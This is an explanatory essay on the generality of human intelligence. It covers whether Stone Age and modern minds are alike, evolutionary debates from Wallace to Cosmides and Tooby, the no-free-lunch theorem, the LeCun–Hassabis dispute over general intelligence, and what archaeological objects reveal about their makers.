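# The generality of human intelligence: Stone Age minds, modern minds and machine learning

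## What the claim says and where it came from

The generality of human intelligence is the idea that people can learn an open-ended range of skills, including many that played no part in their evolution, such as algebra or flying an aircraft. Writers on prehistory often add that Stone Age people were born with about as much of this ability as people today, and writers on artificial intelligence often add that computers lack it. Archaeologists, geneticists, psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists all have evidence about these claims, and they disagree about how far the claims are true.

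Suppose a newborn from a band of foragers (people who live mainly by hunting and gathering) of 40,000 years ago were raised by a family in a present-day city. Would the child learn to read, pass exams and hold down an office job about as well as the neighbours' children? And would a city newborn raised in the band learn tracking, toolmaking and which plants are safe to eat about as well as the foragers' children? The British Academy's *Becoming Human* (2005), a notice for a lecture by the archaeologist Colin Renfrew, gives the familiar answer that, according to DNA studies, a baby born now would be hard to tell from one born 40,000 years ago.

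It matters that both travellers are infants, because an adult's failure in the other era would not reveal much about what that person could have learned from birth. Popular Science's *Could A Human From 100,000 Years Ago Function Today?* notes, in its account of a video on the same question, that most adults today lack the motor skills of their ancestors. An adult office worker would probably starve in the Ice Age, and an adult hunter brought to the present would be unable to spell.

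### Three claims that travel together

The thought experiment helps to separate three claims. *Sameness* is the claim that average inborn capacities have hardly changed since some date in the Stone Age. *Generality* is the claim that those capacities make a person a general-purpose learner, meaning a system that can acquire skills in many unrelated fields, including fields it was neither built nor selected by evolution to handle. *Contrast* is the claim that machine learning systems, which are programs that acquire skills from data, lack this generality.

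If the Stone Age child did well in the city, that would be evidence that Stone Age and modern minds are the same. It would be less clear evidence that human intelligence is general, since reading and driving may use mechanisms that evolved for seeing and handling things. It would not be evidence about machines.

Sameness and generality could each be true without the other. The mind might consist of specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve one kind of problem, such as recognising faces, and the whole set might have stayed the same for 40,000 years. Or people of both periods might be able to learn almost anything, while natural selection since the start of farming has changed how quickly they learn on average. A machine that learned as broadly as a person would disprove contrast without affecting either claim about people. Contrast could be true even if sameness is false, because it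 compares today's people with today's machines. But it depends partly on generality. If human minds turn out to be sets of specialised mechanisms, machines may still be narrow, but that would no longer distinguish them from people.

### Capacity, performance and "inborn"

Capacity is what a person could learn to do given a suitable upbringing. Performance is what a person or system does on a given task at a given time. Researchers can observe only performance, and most arguments about Stone Age minds go wrong when they infer capacity from it. Some archaeologists take art, ornament and complex tools as signs of "behavioural modernity", and so of a mind like ours, but archaeologists dispute which finds count. As the philosopher Kim Sterelny notes, many of these signs appear, vanish and reappear as an inborn capacity could not, though a practice easily can.

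"Inborn" also needs care, because no trait develops without an environment. A child who is never exposed to a language does not speak one. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, causes severe intellectual disability on an ordinary diet, but a child with the same genes develops more or less normally on a diet low in one amino acid. An inborn trait also need not be present at birth. Adult teeth, for example, take years to appear but are not learned. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a survey of adults in the United States, assumed that people think otherwise, regarding what a newborn already has as innate and what takes years to develop as in some sense learned.

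One workable definition is that a difference between two groups is inborn if it would remain after both had grown up in the same conditions. The result may depend on which conditions those are. Children from the two periods might do equally well in the city but unequally in the camp, or the other way round, so the reverse experiment could show something the original does not.

The claim of sameness is also about averages, and individuals can differ widely even when averages are equal. If test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, as IQ scores do, two people picked at random from one population will differ by about 17 points on average. Suppose the Stone Age average differed from today's by 3 points. If one person were picked at random from each period, the person from the period with the higher average would score higher about 56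 per cent of the time, and researchers would need roughly 400 infants from each period for a good chance of detecting the gap. One time-travelling baby could show that a capacity existed in the Stone Age, but almost nothing about the average.

### How the claim changes with the date

| Years ago | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | Oldest fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, in Africa |
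| About 300,000 to 40,000 | Middle Stone Age in Africa: tools made on stone flakes and, later on, beads and engraved pigment |
| 60,000 to 50,000 | Main dispersal of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa |
| About 50,000 to 12,000 | Upper Palaeolithic in Europe and western Asia: blade tools, figurines, cave paintings |
| About 11,000 | First settled villages in western Asia, with farming soon after |
| A little over 5,000 | First writing, in Mesopotamia and Egypt |

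"Stone Age" is a loose label. Stone tools go back well over two million years, to species with far smaller brains, but the claim of sameness covers only *Homo sapiens*. Even within our species, the choice of date matters a great deal. At 28 years per generation, about 11,000 generations separate the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils from the present, compared with 1,400 since the infant of the thought experiment and fewer than 200 since the first writing. An early date requires stability over a much longer time than a late one, although even the last 11,000 years brought farming, crowding and new diets, and with them new selection pressures.

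The notice for Renfrew's lecture put the comparison at 40,000 years ago, but the printed text, *Becoming Human* (Renfrew, 2006), put it at 60,000. His reason for the earlier date was that DNA from living people traces them to a population in Africa, from which the main dispersal set out 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. The descendants of those who went to Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas all have the capacity for full language, which is hard to explain unless their common ancestors had it before they separated. Renfrew adds that peoples who had long been out of contact took up farming independently, with millet in north China, rice in the south and maize in Central America, and that cities and writing also arose more than once.

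Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution's 'great leap forward'* (2020) uses similar reasoning to trace the behaviours that all living peoples share to a much older common source, in southern Africa 300,000 years ago. According to the article, all peoples might have become fully human separately, in the same way and at the same time, but a single origin is more likely.

This is a good argument that a capacity existed before the dispersal, but a weak one about its degree. If a population could speak, all its descendants probably can too, but selection may still have changed how well they learn or remember on average. Renfrew nonetheless concluded that a child born today would be "very little different" in its genes, and hence in its innate capacities, from one born 60,000 years ago. Khan (2009), in *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation*, took up a complaint by the anthropologist John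 Hawks that Renfrew was describing a species that had stopped changing genetically.

Many others shared Renfrew's view. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said in 2000 that there had been "no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50,000 years", and most evolutionists of the time agreed, according to the psychologist Lance Workman in *Are we still evolving?*. McAuliffe (2009), in *They Don't Make Homo Sapiens Like They Used To*, described the view as practically doctrine. Taken literally, it is wrong. PBS's *Are We Still Evolving?* gives the examples of blue eyes and light skin, which probably arose many thousands of years after people left Africa. The mind could have stayed the same while the body changed, but those who claim it did need evidence specific to the mind, because they cannot infer it from a general halt in evolution.

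### Descartes and the universal instrument

The contrast with machines dates from 1637, when the French philosopher René Descartes imagined a machine that looked like a human body and imitated human actions as closely as possible. He proposed two tests, conversation and breadth, that would distinguish it from a person. The machine might utter words when someone touched it in a certain spot, but it could not reply to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might also do several things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others, just as a clock keeps time more accurately than any person but can do nothing else.

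Descartes expected the failure because he thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each particular action, and life presents too many situations for any machine, in practice, to hold enough arrangements. Reason, he wrote, is a "universal instrument" that can be used in every kind of situation. He also took animals' great skill at some tasks and helplessness at others as proof that they had no reason at all.

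The weak point is the premise that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. That is true of a clock, but a programmable computer takes on a new arrangement with every program, and a machine learning system adjusts its own settings as it works through data, so nobody has to build in each action by hand. The conversation test is also weaker now, since language models appear to reply to the sense of most of what people type. The test of breadth holds up better, and its warning that excellence at one task is no evidence of generality applies to any comparison of minds.

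Descartes also held a version of this claim. He thought that people differ in quickness, imagination and memory, but that reason is whole in each of them. In his own infant experiment, which compared countries instead of ages, he considered how different the same man would become if he grew up among the French or Germans rather than among the Chinese or cannibals. He based his view on the doctrine that members of a species share one form and on his belief that God creates the reasoning soul separately from the body, not on a study of other peoples.

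### From psychic unity to the savage mind

Nineteenth-century travellers collected material that Descartes lacked. Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a German who first went around the world as a ship's doctor, came back with the idea of the "psychic unity of mankind". He thought every human mind inherits the same "elementary ideas", which develop into the "folk ideas" of each people under the influence of geography and history. He wanted to identify the elementary ideas by collecting and comparing beliefs and customs from everywhere. Later writers cite Bastian as an early source of the belief in a shared human intelligence. He did believe that human minds are fundamentally alike, but his theory fits poorly with the claim that human intelligence is general, because a fixed stock of inherited ideas is nearly the opposite of an open-ended ability to learn.

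People still ranked one another despite the idea of psychic unity. In 1877 the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan ranked societies in stages from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, and supposed that similar minds would pass through similar stages. Others ranked the minds themselves. In 1869 Francis Galton, an English pioneer of the statistics of heredity, graded whole peoples by average natural ability, largely from counts of eminent men and travellers' impressions. He placed Africans two grades below the English, and the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above. In the same year Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, puzzled over why foragers had better brains than their way of life seemed to require.

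Galton had inferred people's capacity directly from their performance. The anthropologist Franz Boas, who had worked in Bastian's museum in Berlin as a young man, criticized this inference. In *The Mind of Primitive Man*, which grew out of lectures in Boston and Mexico, Boas (1911) challenged the belief of "civilized" people in their own superiority. He instead explained differences in performance by the knowledge that each generation inherits. Art and Popular Culture's entry on the book quotes him as attributing different logical conclusions to the different character of the knowledge that earlier generations had accumulated. People who reason equally well can therefore reach very different conclusions if they start from different premises.

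Boas was more guarded than his reputation suggests. In the Posen Library's extract, *The Mind of Primitive Man*, he calls his conclusions "on the whole, negative" and says he is not inclined to think that the mental organisation of races differs in fundamental points. In another passage, reproduced in New School Histories' *The Universality of Cultural Traits* (2018), he concedes that anthropologists who assume the unity of the human mind "tacitly disregard quantitative differences which may very well occur". Boas had shown that the evidence for inborn inequality was poor, but he had not measured equality and did not claim to have done so. His comparisons were also between living peoples, so applying his result to the Stone Age requires a further argument, such as Renfrew's from common descent.

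In France the dispute was about logic. The philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl argued in 1910 that thought in what he called inferior societies was "prelogical", by which he meant that it did not avoid contradiction the way European thought does. His best-known example was a report that the Bororo of Brazil said they were red parrots, meaning that they were people and parrots at once. Lévy-Bruhl attributed this to a society's shared beliefs, not its members' brains, so even if he was right about the Bororo, a Bororo infant raised in Paris might grow up to think like a Parisian. In his last notebooks he gave up the division between two mentalities and wrote that mystical thinking occurs in every human mind, though more visibly in some societies.

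Claude Lévi-Strauss, the anthropologist who did most to displace this picture, held that there had never been two kinds of logic. His 1955 essay, *The Structural Study of Myth*, ends by arguing that the logic of myth is as rigorous as that of modern science, and that the difference lies in what people apply it to. A steel axe and a stone axe may be equally well made, he wrote, but the steel one is better because steel is a different material. In *The Savage Mind*, Lévi-Strauss (1962) looked for "invariants" beneath the diversity of societies, and he treated every culture as a logically ordered system whose rules people often follow without being aware of them.

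His material, myths and classifications of plants and animals, counts against the idea that people without writing think confusedly. But whole societies produced this material over many generations, and an analyst then found a pattern in it. It does not show how readily one member of such a society could learn something new, and generality depends on that ability.

### Why the evidence is indirect

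Nobody can test a person who lived 40,000 years ago. *Evolution of genetic networks for human creativity*, a study of gene variants that separate modern people from Neanderthals, notes as one limit of all such work that extinct humans can never be measured. Researchers have to infer mental capacity from traces, and the inference from each kind of trace depends on an assumption.

Bones preserve the size and outer shape of a brain but not its wiring. Ancient DNA preserves gene variants, but any known effects of those variants on the mind were found in people who grew up in modern conditions. Objects are evidence of what people did, but only where it left something durable. A carved bone may survive for 40,000 years, while a song or knowledge of the stars leaves nothing behind. The Genetic Literacy Project article treats bones and DNA as evidence of the hardware, and tools as evidence of hardware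 and software together. Renfrew doubted in an interview that a visitor from space would have picked out the *Homo sapiens* hunters of 30,000 years ago as "the clever bunch" when comparing them with earlier hunters.

Researchers can test living foragers, but not as stand-ins for Stone Age people, because foragers' ancestors have lived through the same 40,000 years as everyone else's, with their own migrations, inventions and natural selection. Researchers can test the contrast between people and machines more directly, because both are available and can be set the same task. They still have to decide what would make that comparison fair, given that an adult has decades of experience and a machine may have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

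## Whether a general-purpose learner can exist and could have evolved

A general-purpose learner might be impossible in principle, or it might be possible but unable to evolve by natural selection. Either way, the claim that human intelligence is general would be false, and people's success at algebra and aviation would need another explanation. The evolutionary question came first, when Alfred Russel Wallace raised it ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

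### Wallace's puzzle

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace started from the principle that selection improves an organ only as far as its owner needs to survive. Setting the average ape's brain size at 10, he put that of "savages" at 26 and that of "civilized man" at 32, and the few prehistoric skulls then known looked no smaller than modern ones. He thought the differences in mental performance were far greater. He believed that some tribes counted only to three or five, and that a ratio of a thousand to one would understate the gap between them and a good mathematician. By his reasoning, selection should have given such people "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", yet they had one almost equal to a philosopher's.

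Wallace concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution, much as breeders had produced the dray-horse for their own purposes. He had sketched the idea in a review the year before. Darwin replied in *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869* that he differed "grievously" from Wallace about man and saw no need for an additional cause. According to *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, SciPer's index entry on a review of Wallace's book, the reviewer attacked the use of brain size by pointing out that elephants and whales have larger brains than Napoleon had.

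Wallace was also badly wrong about foragers, whose lives he thought demanded little more thought than a wolf's. Correcting this error does not solve the puzzle, because no Ice Age hunter needed algebra, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured an ability that nobody used. The puzzle arises only if Ice Age people already had the ability. If it had evolved after farming began, selection might have favoured it directly, but that seems unlikely, since children whose ancestors foraged until recent times learn algebra too.

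### What the spare capacity might have been for

The usual answer is that mathematical ability is a by-product. An organ that evolved for one use can often serve another, as fingers that evolved for gripping can play the piano. But this explanation is incomplete until it specifies what selection favoured and why that also made algebra possible.

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), Pinker tried to supply both parts. He took the first from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who proposed in 1987 that people live by outwitting other species. Most animals and plants defend themselves with speed, armour or poison, and their enemies normally take many generations to evolve a way round the defence, but people can invent a trap, or a way of soaking out the poison, within a lifetime. Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by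 the insects at its mouth, smoke it, find the other exits by where the smoke comes out, seal them, and listen at the ground for the animal. On one occasion they pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so the sound would show them where to dig.

If foraging takes this much reasoning, the gap Wallace saw between need and ability shrinks. Pinker also cites data showing that men in foraging societies eat more than they bring home until about 18, and that their output peaks at about 32. One would expect this if hunting depended more on knowledge than on strength.

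The reasoning used in hunting doesn't by itself explain how people can do algebra. The second part of Pinker's answer is metaphorical abstraction, his term for reusing ideas about space and force to think about other subjects. English speakers say that a meeting goes from three to four o'clock, just as they say that a messenger goes from one city to another. The logic carries over too. If a ball moves from the table to the floor, it is no longer on the table, and if Michael gives the ball to Lisa, Michael no longer has it. A mind that can treat the value of a variable as a position, and a cause as a push, has some of the basic tools for science.

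These might be dead idioms that each generation memorises, but Pinker points to mistakes that children could not have copied from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" The mistakes are good evidence that children connect space with time for themselves, but much weaker evidence that such connections are enough for calculus. Pinker adds that science does not come easily to people, whose untaught physics resembles a medieval theory of motion more than Newton's. His account predicts that people can learn abstract subjects but will need a good deal of help, which is roughly what happens in schools. *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, treats Pinker's article as a by-product account that may well be right.

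Others think foraging cannot explain so much ability. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* revives Wallace's claim that human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah required, and proposes that mate choice produced the excess. Mate choice can push a trait past its practical use, as in the peacock's tail. But nobody has an independent estimate of how much intelligence the savannah required, and the argument depends on one.

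A third group of answers is based on environmental change. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts argued in the 1990s that repeated climate swings in the human past removed populations with fixed habits and favoured those that could adjust. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, likewise described general mechanisms as fallible but powerful tools for reaching evolved goals in new and uncertain surroundings.

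Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argued that it is difficult to explain how an ability to solve new problems could have evolved. Natural selection builds complex organs by favouring the same thing over many generations, and a new problem has by definition not occurred before. Chiappe and MacDonald tried to loosen this requirement for recurrence by counting anything that aids reproduction often enough as an adaptation. Koenigshofer replied that "often enough" still requires recurrence.

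His own solution is that new problems differ on the surface but share an abstract structure. A flood, an unfamiliar plant and a strange enemy look different, but in all three cases similar things tend to behave alike, some events go together, and causes produce effects. Those regularities have held in every generation, so selection could have produced mechanisms that exploit them. This seems right, and it explains most of Wallace's puzzle, because a mind that evolved to track similarity and cause should also work on levers and equations. The argument leaves open whether selection in fact produced such a mind, or produced a separate mechanism for each of the problems that mattered most.

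### The case for a mind of many specialists

In *Origins of domain specificity*, an influential statement of evolutionary psychology, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argued that the mind has separate devices for different problems. Their first premise is that different problems usually need different solutions, and that a specialist does each job better than a generalist can. The body has a heart for pumping blood and a liver for removing poisons, rather than one organ that does both. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. With a single call, listeners would not know whether to climb a tree to escape a leopard or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle.

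A learner also needs a way to tell success from failure, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single measure would work. In evolutionary terms, sex with a sibling is a mistake, but so is refusing to help a sibling in need. Someone who learned from the first case to avoid relatives altogether would do badly in the second. A person also could not choose a good mate using the tastes that guide them to good food. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are incompatible definitions of success.

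They also argue that some useful rules are impossible to learn in one lifetime because nobody lives to see the results. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a girl 3 units of reproductive success and gain him 4. Full siblings are related by one half, so under W. D. Hamilton's rule of kin selection she should help only if the cost is less than half the benefit. Half the benefit is 2, so she should not help. Her mother is equally related to both children and gains whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, so she will urge the girl to help. The girl cannot observe the effect on her descendants, and the people around her have an interest in teaching her a different rule. Natural selection can produce the rule because it acts on the outcomes of thousands of generations.

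The last premise is combinatorial explosion. A learner with no inborn hints about what matters has to consider every option, and the number of options multiplies with each step. Ten choices at each of ten steps make ten billion possible plans, which would take more than 300 years to consider at one per second.

Together these premises make a strong case against a mind with no inborn content. Cosmides and Tooby conclude much the same, that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved, although some mechanisms may be general if specialised ones surround them. Few people now defend the blank mind, so the disagreement is over how much the general mechanisms contribute. Only the premise about specialists bears directly on that question, and it is the most doubtful, because a specialist that is better while its problem stays the same may be useless when the problem changes.

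### Replies to the specialist view

Chiappe and MacDonald argue that people have inborn goals but can work out for themselves how to reach them. Hunger, fear and sexual attraction can each define success in their own area, and people use a general ability to reason and plan to find ways of achieving it. On this view, people can use working memory, which lets them hold and combine information for a few seconds, to apply the output of specialised mechanisms to problems that none of those mechanisms evolved to solve. This answers the objection about measures of success, because evolution need only supply the measures.

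The philosopher David Buller denied that different solutions require different inborn mechanisms. He argued that one learning procedure can produce many specialised skills, so a person could learn what makes a good meal and what makes a good spouse by the same means without confusing the two. He compared the brain to the immune system, which produces antibodies against diseases that no ancestor ever caught. Selection built the process that generates antibodies rather than each antibody. If he is right, an adult mind full of specialists is compatible with a general learner at birth. Observing adults will not settle the matter, so researchers study what infants know early on and how uniform the cortex is.

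Kim Sterelny accepts specialised mechanisms where the environment provides stable, reliable signals, but he objects that people rarely live in such environments. They change their surroundings by hunting out game, moving and inventing tools, and they face rivals who try to mislead them. For example, a cheat can learn to exploit a fixed rule about whom to trust. Sterelny thinks people cope mainly by learning from the previous generation, in settings that adults have arranged to make learning easier.

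Combinatorial explosion is a weaker objection than it was in 1994, because machine learning systems now work without considering every option. A neural network, a program loosely modelled on connections between brain cells, starts with arbitrary settings and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction reduces its errors. Much the same procedure works on text, photographs and board positions. Designers must supply a measure of error and also build in other assumptions, so a neural network is not a blank mind, but it shows that a learner can search an enormous space without a separate device for each subject.

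The specialist view also has trouble explaining why people can learn vastly more tasks that are new to their species than chimpanzees can. More mechanisms for ancestral problems would explain why people are better at those problems, but would not by themselves explain why people can learn to program computers. Cosmides and Tooby call such skills side-effects and note that most people do them rather badly. That is fair about mental arithmetic but less convincing about reading, which people do fast and without effort after a few years of practice.

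A mind with enough specialized mental tools might be general. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this on his blog, Overcoming Bias, by analogy with the chemistry of single-celled organisms. A cell that can live in many environments makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one of them, and the surplus lets new chemical pathways evolve through small random changes. Hanson also describes a toy problem in which a circuit of sixteen logic gates, the simplest parts of a computer, can evolve new functions easily while a circuit of four gates cannot. He suggests that the brain has a similar surplus of mental tools, and that learning is largely a search for useful ways to connect them.

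People often recover abilities after brain damage, which fits Hanson's proposal because other combinations of tools could do the same job. But a general learner with spare tissue might recover too, so such recovery does not favour his proposal over its rivals. The proposal is more useful as a reminder that a system can be general even when each of its tools is specialised.

### A Stone Age mind that is not general

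Cosmides and Tooby sum up their view in the slogan that modern skulls house a Stone Age mind. They accept that our minds are much the same as those of Stone Age people, because complex mental machinery evolves too slowly to have changed much since farming and cities began. But they use this sameness to argue against generality. If the machinery evolved to solve the problems of Ice Age foragers, they argue, there is no reason to expect it to work well on anything else.

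Kevin Laland, a biologist at St Andrews, takes nearly the opposite position on both points. In Scientific American's *Fast-Evolving Brains Helped Humans out of the Stone Age*, he cites hundreds of genetic changes within the past tens of thousands of years and calls it implausible that none affected how the brain works. He also thinks the mind is highly flexible. He and his colleagues compare it to a set of musical instruments whose tune depends on upbringing and culture, rather than a jukebox full of recorded behaviours. He adds that the human population grew when people moved into towns, which would be odd if their minds suited only the savannah.

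The growth of towns is weak evidence of how well people's minds were adapted to living in them, because grain can feed even a badly adapted population. A gene active in the brain may change in response to disease or diet without altering how anyone learns.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on what any learner can do, whether or not it evolved. In 1996 the physicist David Wolpert proved that all learning methods have the same error rate on cases they have not yet seen, when that rate is averaged over every possible rule for assigning answers to cases, with each rule given equal weight. This result is now called the no-free-lunch theorem for learning.

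For example, if there are three kinds of mushroom, and each is either safe or poisonous, there are eight possible worlds. Two learners find out whether the first two kinds are safe and have to guess about the third. One guesses that it is the same as the second, and the other guesses the opposite.

| First (known) | Second (known) | Third (unknown) | Guess "same as second" | Guess "opposite of second" |
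|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four worlds out of eight. No other method would do better, because whatever the learner has found out about the first two mushrooms, two worlds remain, and the third mushroom differs between them. In larger cases too, however many examples a learner has seen, half the rules that fit them give one answer for any unseen example and half give the other.

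So no learner is best in every possible world, and in that sense a universal learner cannot exist. But the proof depends on treating all worlds as equally likely. Suppose instead that mushrooms in one wood tend to be alike, so that the two uniform worlds, all safe and all poisonous, have a 40 per cent chance each and the other six share the remaining 20 per cent. The learner that guesses "same" is now right about 87 per cent of the time, and the one that guesses "opposite" about 13 per cent. "Same" is an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others, and it works here because mushrooms in this wood tend to be alike.

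Giving every possible rule equal weight is a strange assumption about the real world. With 100 kinds of mushroom there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible rules, and fewer than one in a thousand trillion of them has a description less than half as long as the full list of answers. Nearly all the rest have no pattern to find. In a world like that, past experience would be no guide to anything, so a brain would use up food without any benefit and no species would have evolved one. The existence of animals that learn is evidence that the real world has patterns to learn.

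The theorem is compatible with a learner that is general in our world. Such a learner needs biases that suit regularities found almost everywhere, and Koenigshofer's similarity, co-occurrence and causation are good candidates. The theorem does not show how widely any particular set of biases will work. It also does not favour a mind of many specialists, since a specialist is a learner with a stronger bias that works in fewer places.

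### LeCun and Hassabis

The question became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example that people are poor at chess because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. He had called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" in an earlier talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

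Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder recounts, he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Hassabis was pointing to the same surplus ability that puzzled Wallace, but he offered it as proof of generality. But no single person invented the 747, so it is partly evidence of what people can build up over generations.

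LeCun replied with a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send the brain about 10<sup>301,030</sup> different signals, and the number of ways to sort those signals into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that power. A brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections. At 32 bits for each, a complete description takes 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so all possible brains of that size could sort the signals in at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways. Because this is a tiny fraction of the total, LeCun concluded that people are ridiculously specialised.

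The arithmetic is correct, but nothing could meet the standard. Storing a typical sorting would take a table with 10<sup>301,030</sup> entries, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. By this count, a person and Descartes's clock are about equally narrow. Nearly all the sortings are also patternless, so the count shows the same thing as the no-free-lunch theorem and adds little about people.

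A thought experiment that LeCun has used elsewhere comes closer to showing a real limit. In it, a device scrambles the fibres of a newborn's optic nerve in a fixed random order. The signal would contain as much information as before, but LeCun expects that the child would never see properly, because the visual brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. Image-recognition networks that rely on neighbouring pixels have the same weakness. A network that doesn't rely on them does equally well on scrambled and ordinary pictures, but it usually does worse than the others on ordinary ones. If LeCun is right about the child, human vision is specialised for the kind of images found in the world.

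Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone writes a program that learns. Taken literally, the claim that one system could learn anything computable is also false, at least if learning means working out a pattern from examples. The following argument resembles one the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in 1963. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string that the program gets wrong at every digit, by running it at each step and writing down the digit it did not predict. The string is computable, because this procedure computes it. Another program could predict that string, but would fail on a string built the same way to defeat it.

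LeCun granted during the exchange that the disagreement was largely about words, and that a trained person with endless pens and paper could in principle compute whatever a Turing machine can, but he objected that people would be hopelessly slow at most of it. It may therefore be more useful to ask how many of the tasks that arise in this world a person can learn, and with how much experience, than to ask whether people are general in the abstract. François Chollet, a designer of tests for artificial intelligence, built his definition of intelligence around how much experience learning takes. LeCun has not softened his view. A later paper he co-wrote, described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, argues that evolution specialised human intelligence and that people cannot see their own blind spots.

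### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A brain with pencil and paper is such a computer, so in Deutsch's view no alien or machine could have a kind of understanding that people could not. Aliens or machines could only think faster or remember more, and people can make up the difference with tools.

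Deutsch also offers an answer to Wallace, suggesting that creativity first evolved because it helped people acquire the customs of their group. A child cannot copy a custom just by copying movements, and has to guess what the adults are trying to do. Someone who can guess at the ideas behind behaviour can also guess at the causes of the tides, even if almost nobody did for thousands of years. Because Deutsch regards universality as something a mind either has or lacks, any Stone Age people who had it would have had all of it, though they might still have differed from living people in speed or memory.

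The weakest step in the argument is the one from running a program to understanding it. A clerk could work through a weather forecast by hand, one multiplication at a time, without learning anything about the weather. The universality of computers therefore does not show that people can explain everything that can be explained. Deutsch would agree that calculation is not explanation, and he holds that nobody yet knows how creativity works, so the claim that creativity has no limits cannot rest on the theory of computation alone.

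Speed and memory may also matter more than he allows. If an explanation took a thousand years to read, no one could understand it, and having a computer read it for them would not obviously change that.

Noam Chomsky has long argued that human understanding probably has limits, because people are animals. A rat can learn many mazes but not one in which the correct turn depends on prime numbers, and human minds may have similar limits. Deutsch thinks that anyone who puts part of nature beyond explanation might as well believe in the supernatural. This does not fully answer Chomsky, who argues that a natural explanation might exist that people are unable to find. Physicists have learned to work with quantum theory even though it defies ordinary intuition, which gives Deutsch some support. But such successes cannot settle the matter, because when something remains unexplained, nobody can tell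 whether people are unable to explain it or have not done so yet.

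## What Stone Age objects show about their makers

Archaeologists who study ancient minds have to infer the actions that produced an object and then, which is harder, the abilities those actions required. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) collects the inferences that researchers have proposed, including from snares to working memory, from boats to advanced planning, from beadwork to complex communication and from cave paintings to language.

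### From objects to minds

Hafted tools, which have a separate handle, suggest that their makers planned ahead. The maker of a stone-tipped spear, for example, needs a point, a shaft and something to fix them together, and may have to find and prepare these in different places on different days. The maker therefore seems to have kept the finished tool in mind through many steps. Lyn Wadley and colleagues tested part of this argument by making glue from plant gum and ochre, a red or yellow iron mineral, as people in South Africa did about 70,000 years ago. The researchers had to keep adjusting the mixture and the heat of the fire, and argued that the original glue makers must have done so too.

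An object is evidence only of the simplest process that could have produced it, and archaeologists may not have thought of that process. Neanderthals used birch tar as glue. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and colleagues made usable tar by burning birch bark beside smooth stones and scraping off what collected on them. Many researchers had previously taken the glue as evidence that Neanderthals could distil tar without air, a delicate process. A person can also follow a recipe without being able to invent it, so even a glue that is hard to make is better evidence of what its maker could learn than of what the maker could have worked out alone.

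The argument from beads to symbols has more steps. A hole in a shell may be natural, so archaeologists look for several shells of one kind with holes in the same place, and for polish where a string would have rubbed. If they find both, somebody probably wore the shells. An ornament is of little use unless other people notice it and take it to mean something, such as membership of a group, so the wearers probably shared a convention. Some researchers add that wearers have to imagine how they look to others. Only the early steps rest on physical traces. People may wear a bright shell simply because it catches the eye. Ochre is just as ambiguous, since people can use it in ritual but also as glue, camouflage or insect repellent.

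The argument from art to language is that a painted pig and the word "pig" both stand for an absent animal, so if both depend on one ability, painters probably also talked. The linguist Robert Berwick and colleagues called symbolic behaviour "an indirect proxy for language". They dated its first signs to about 100,000 years ago or less, and inferred that language is recent. But paintings resemble words rather than grammar, and children's understanding of symbols does not develop in step with their grammar. Even if the link holds, a painting shows only that language is at least as old as the painting. People could have talked for 200,000 years before making any painting that survived.

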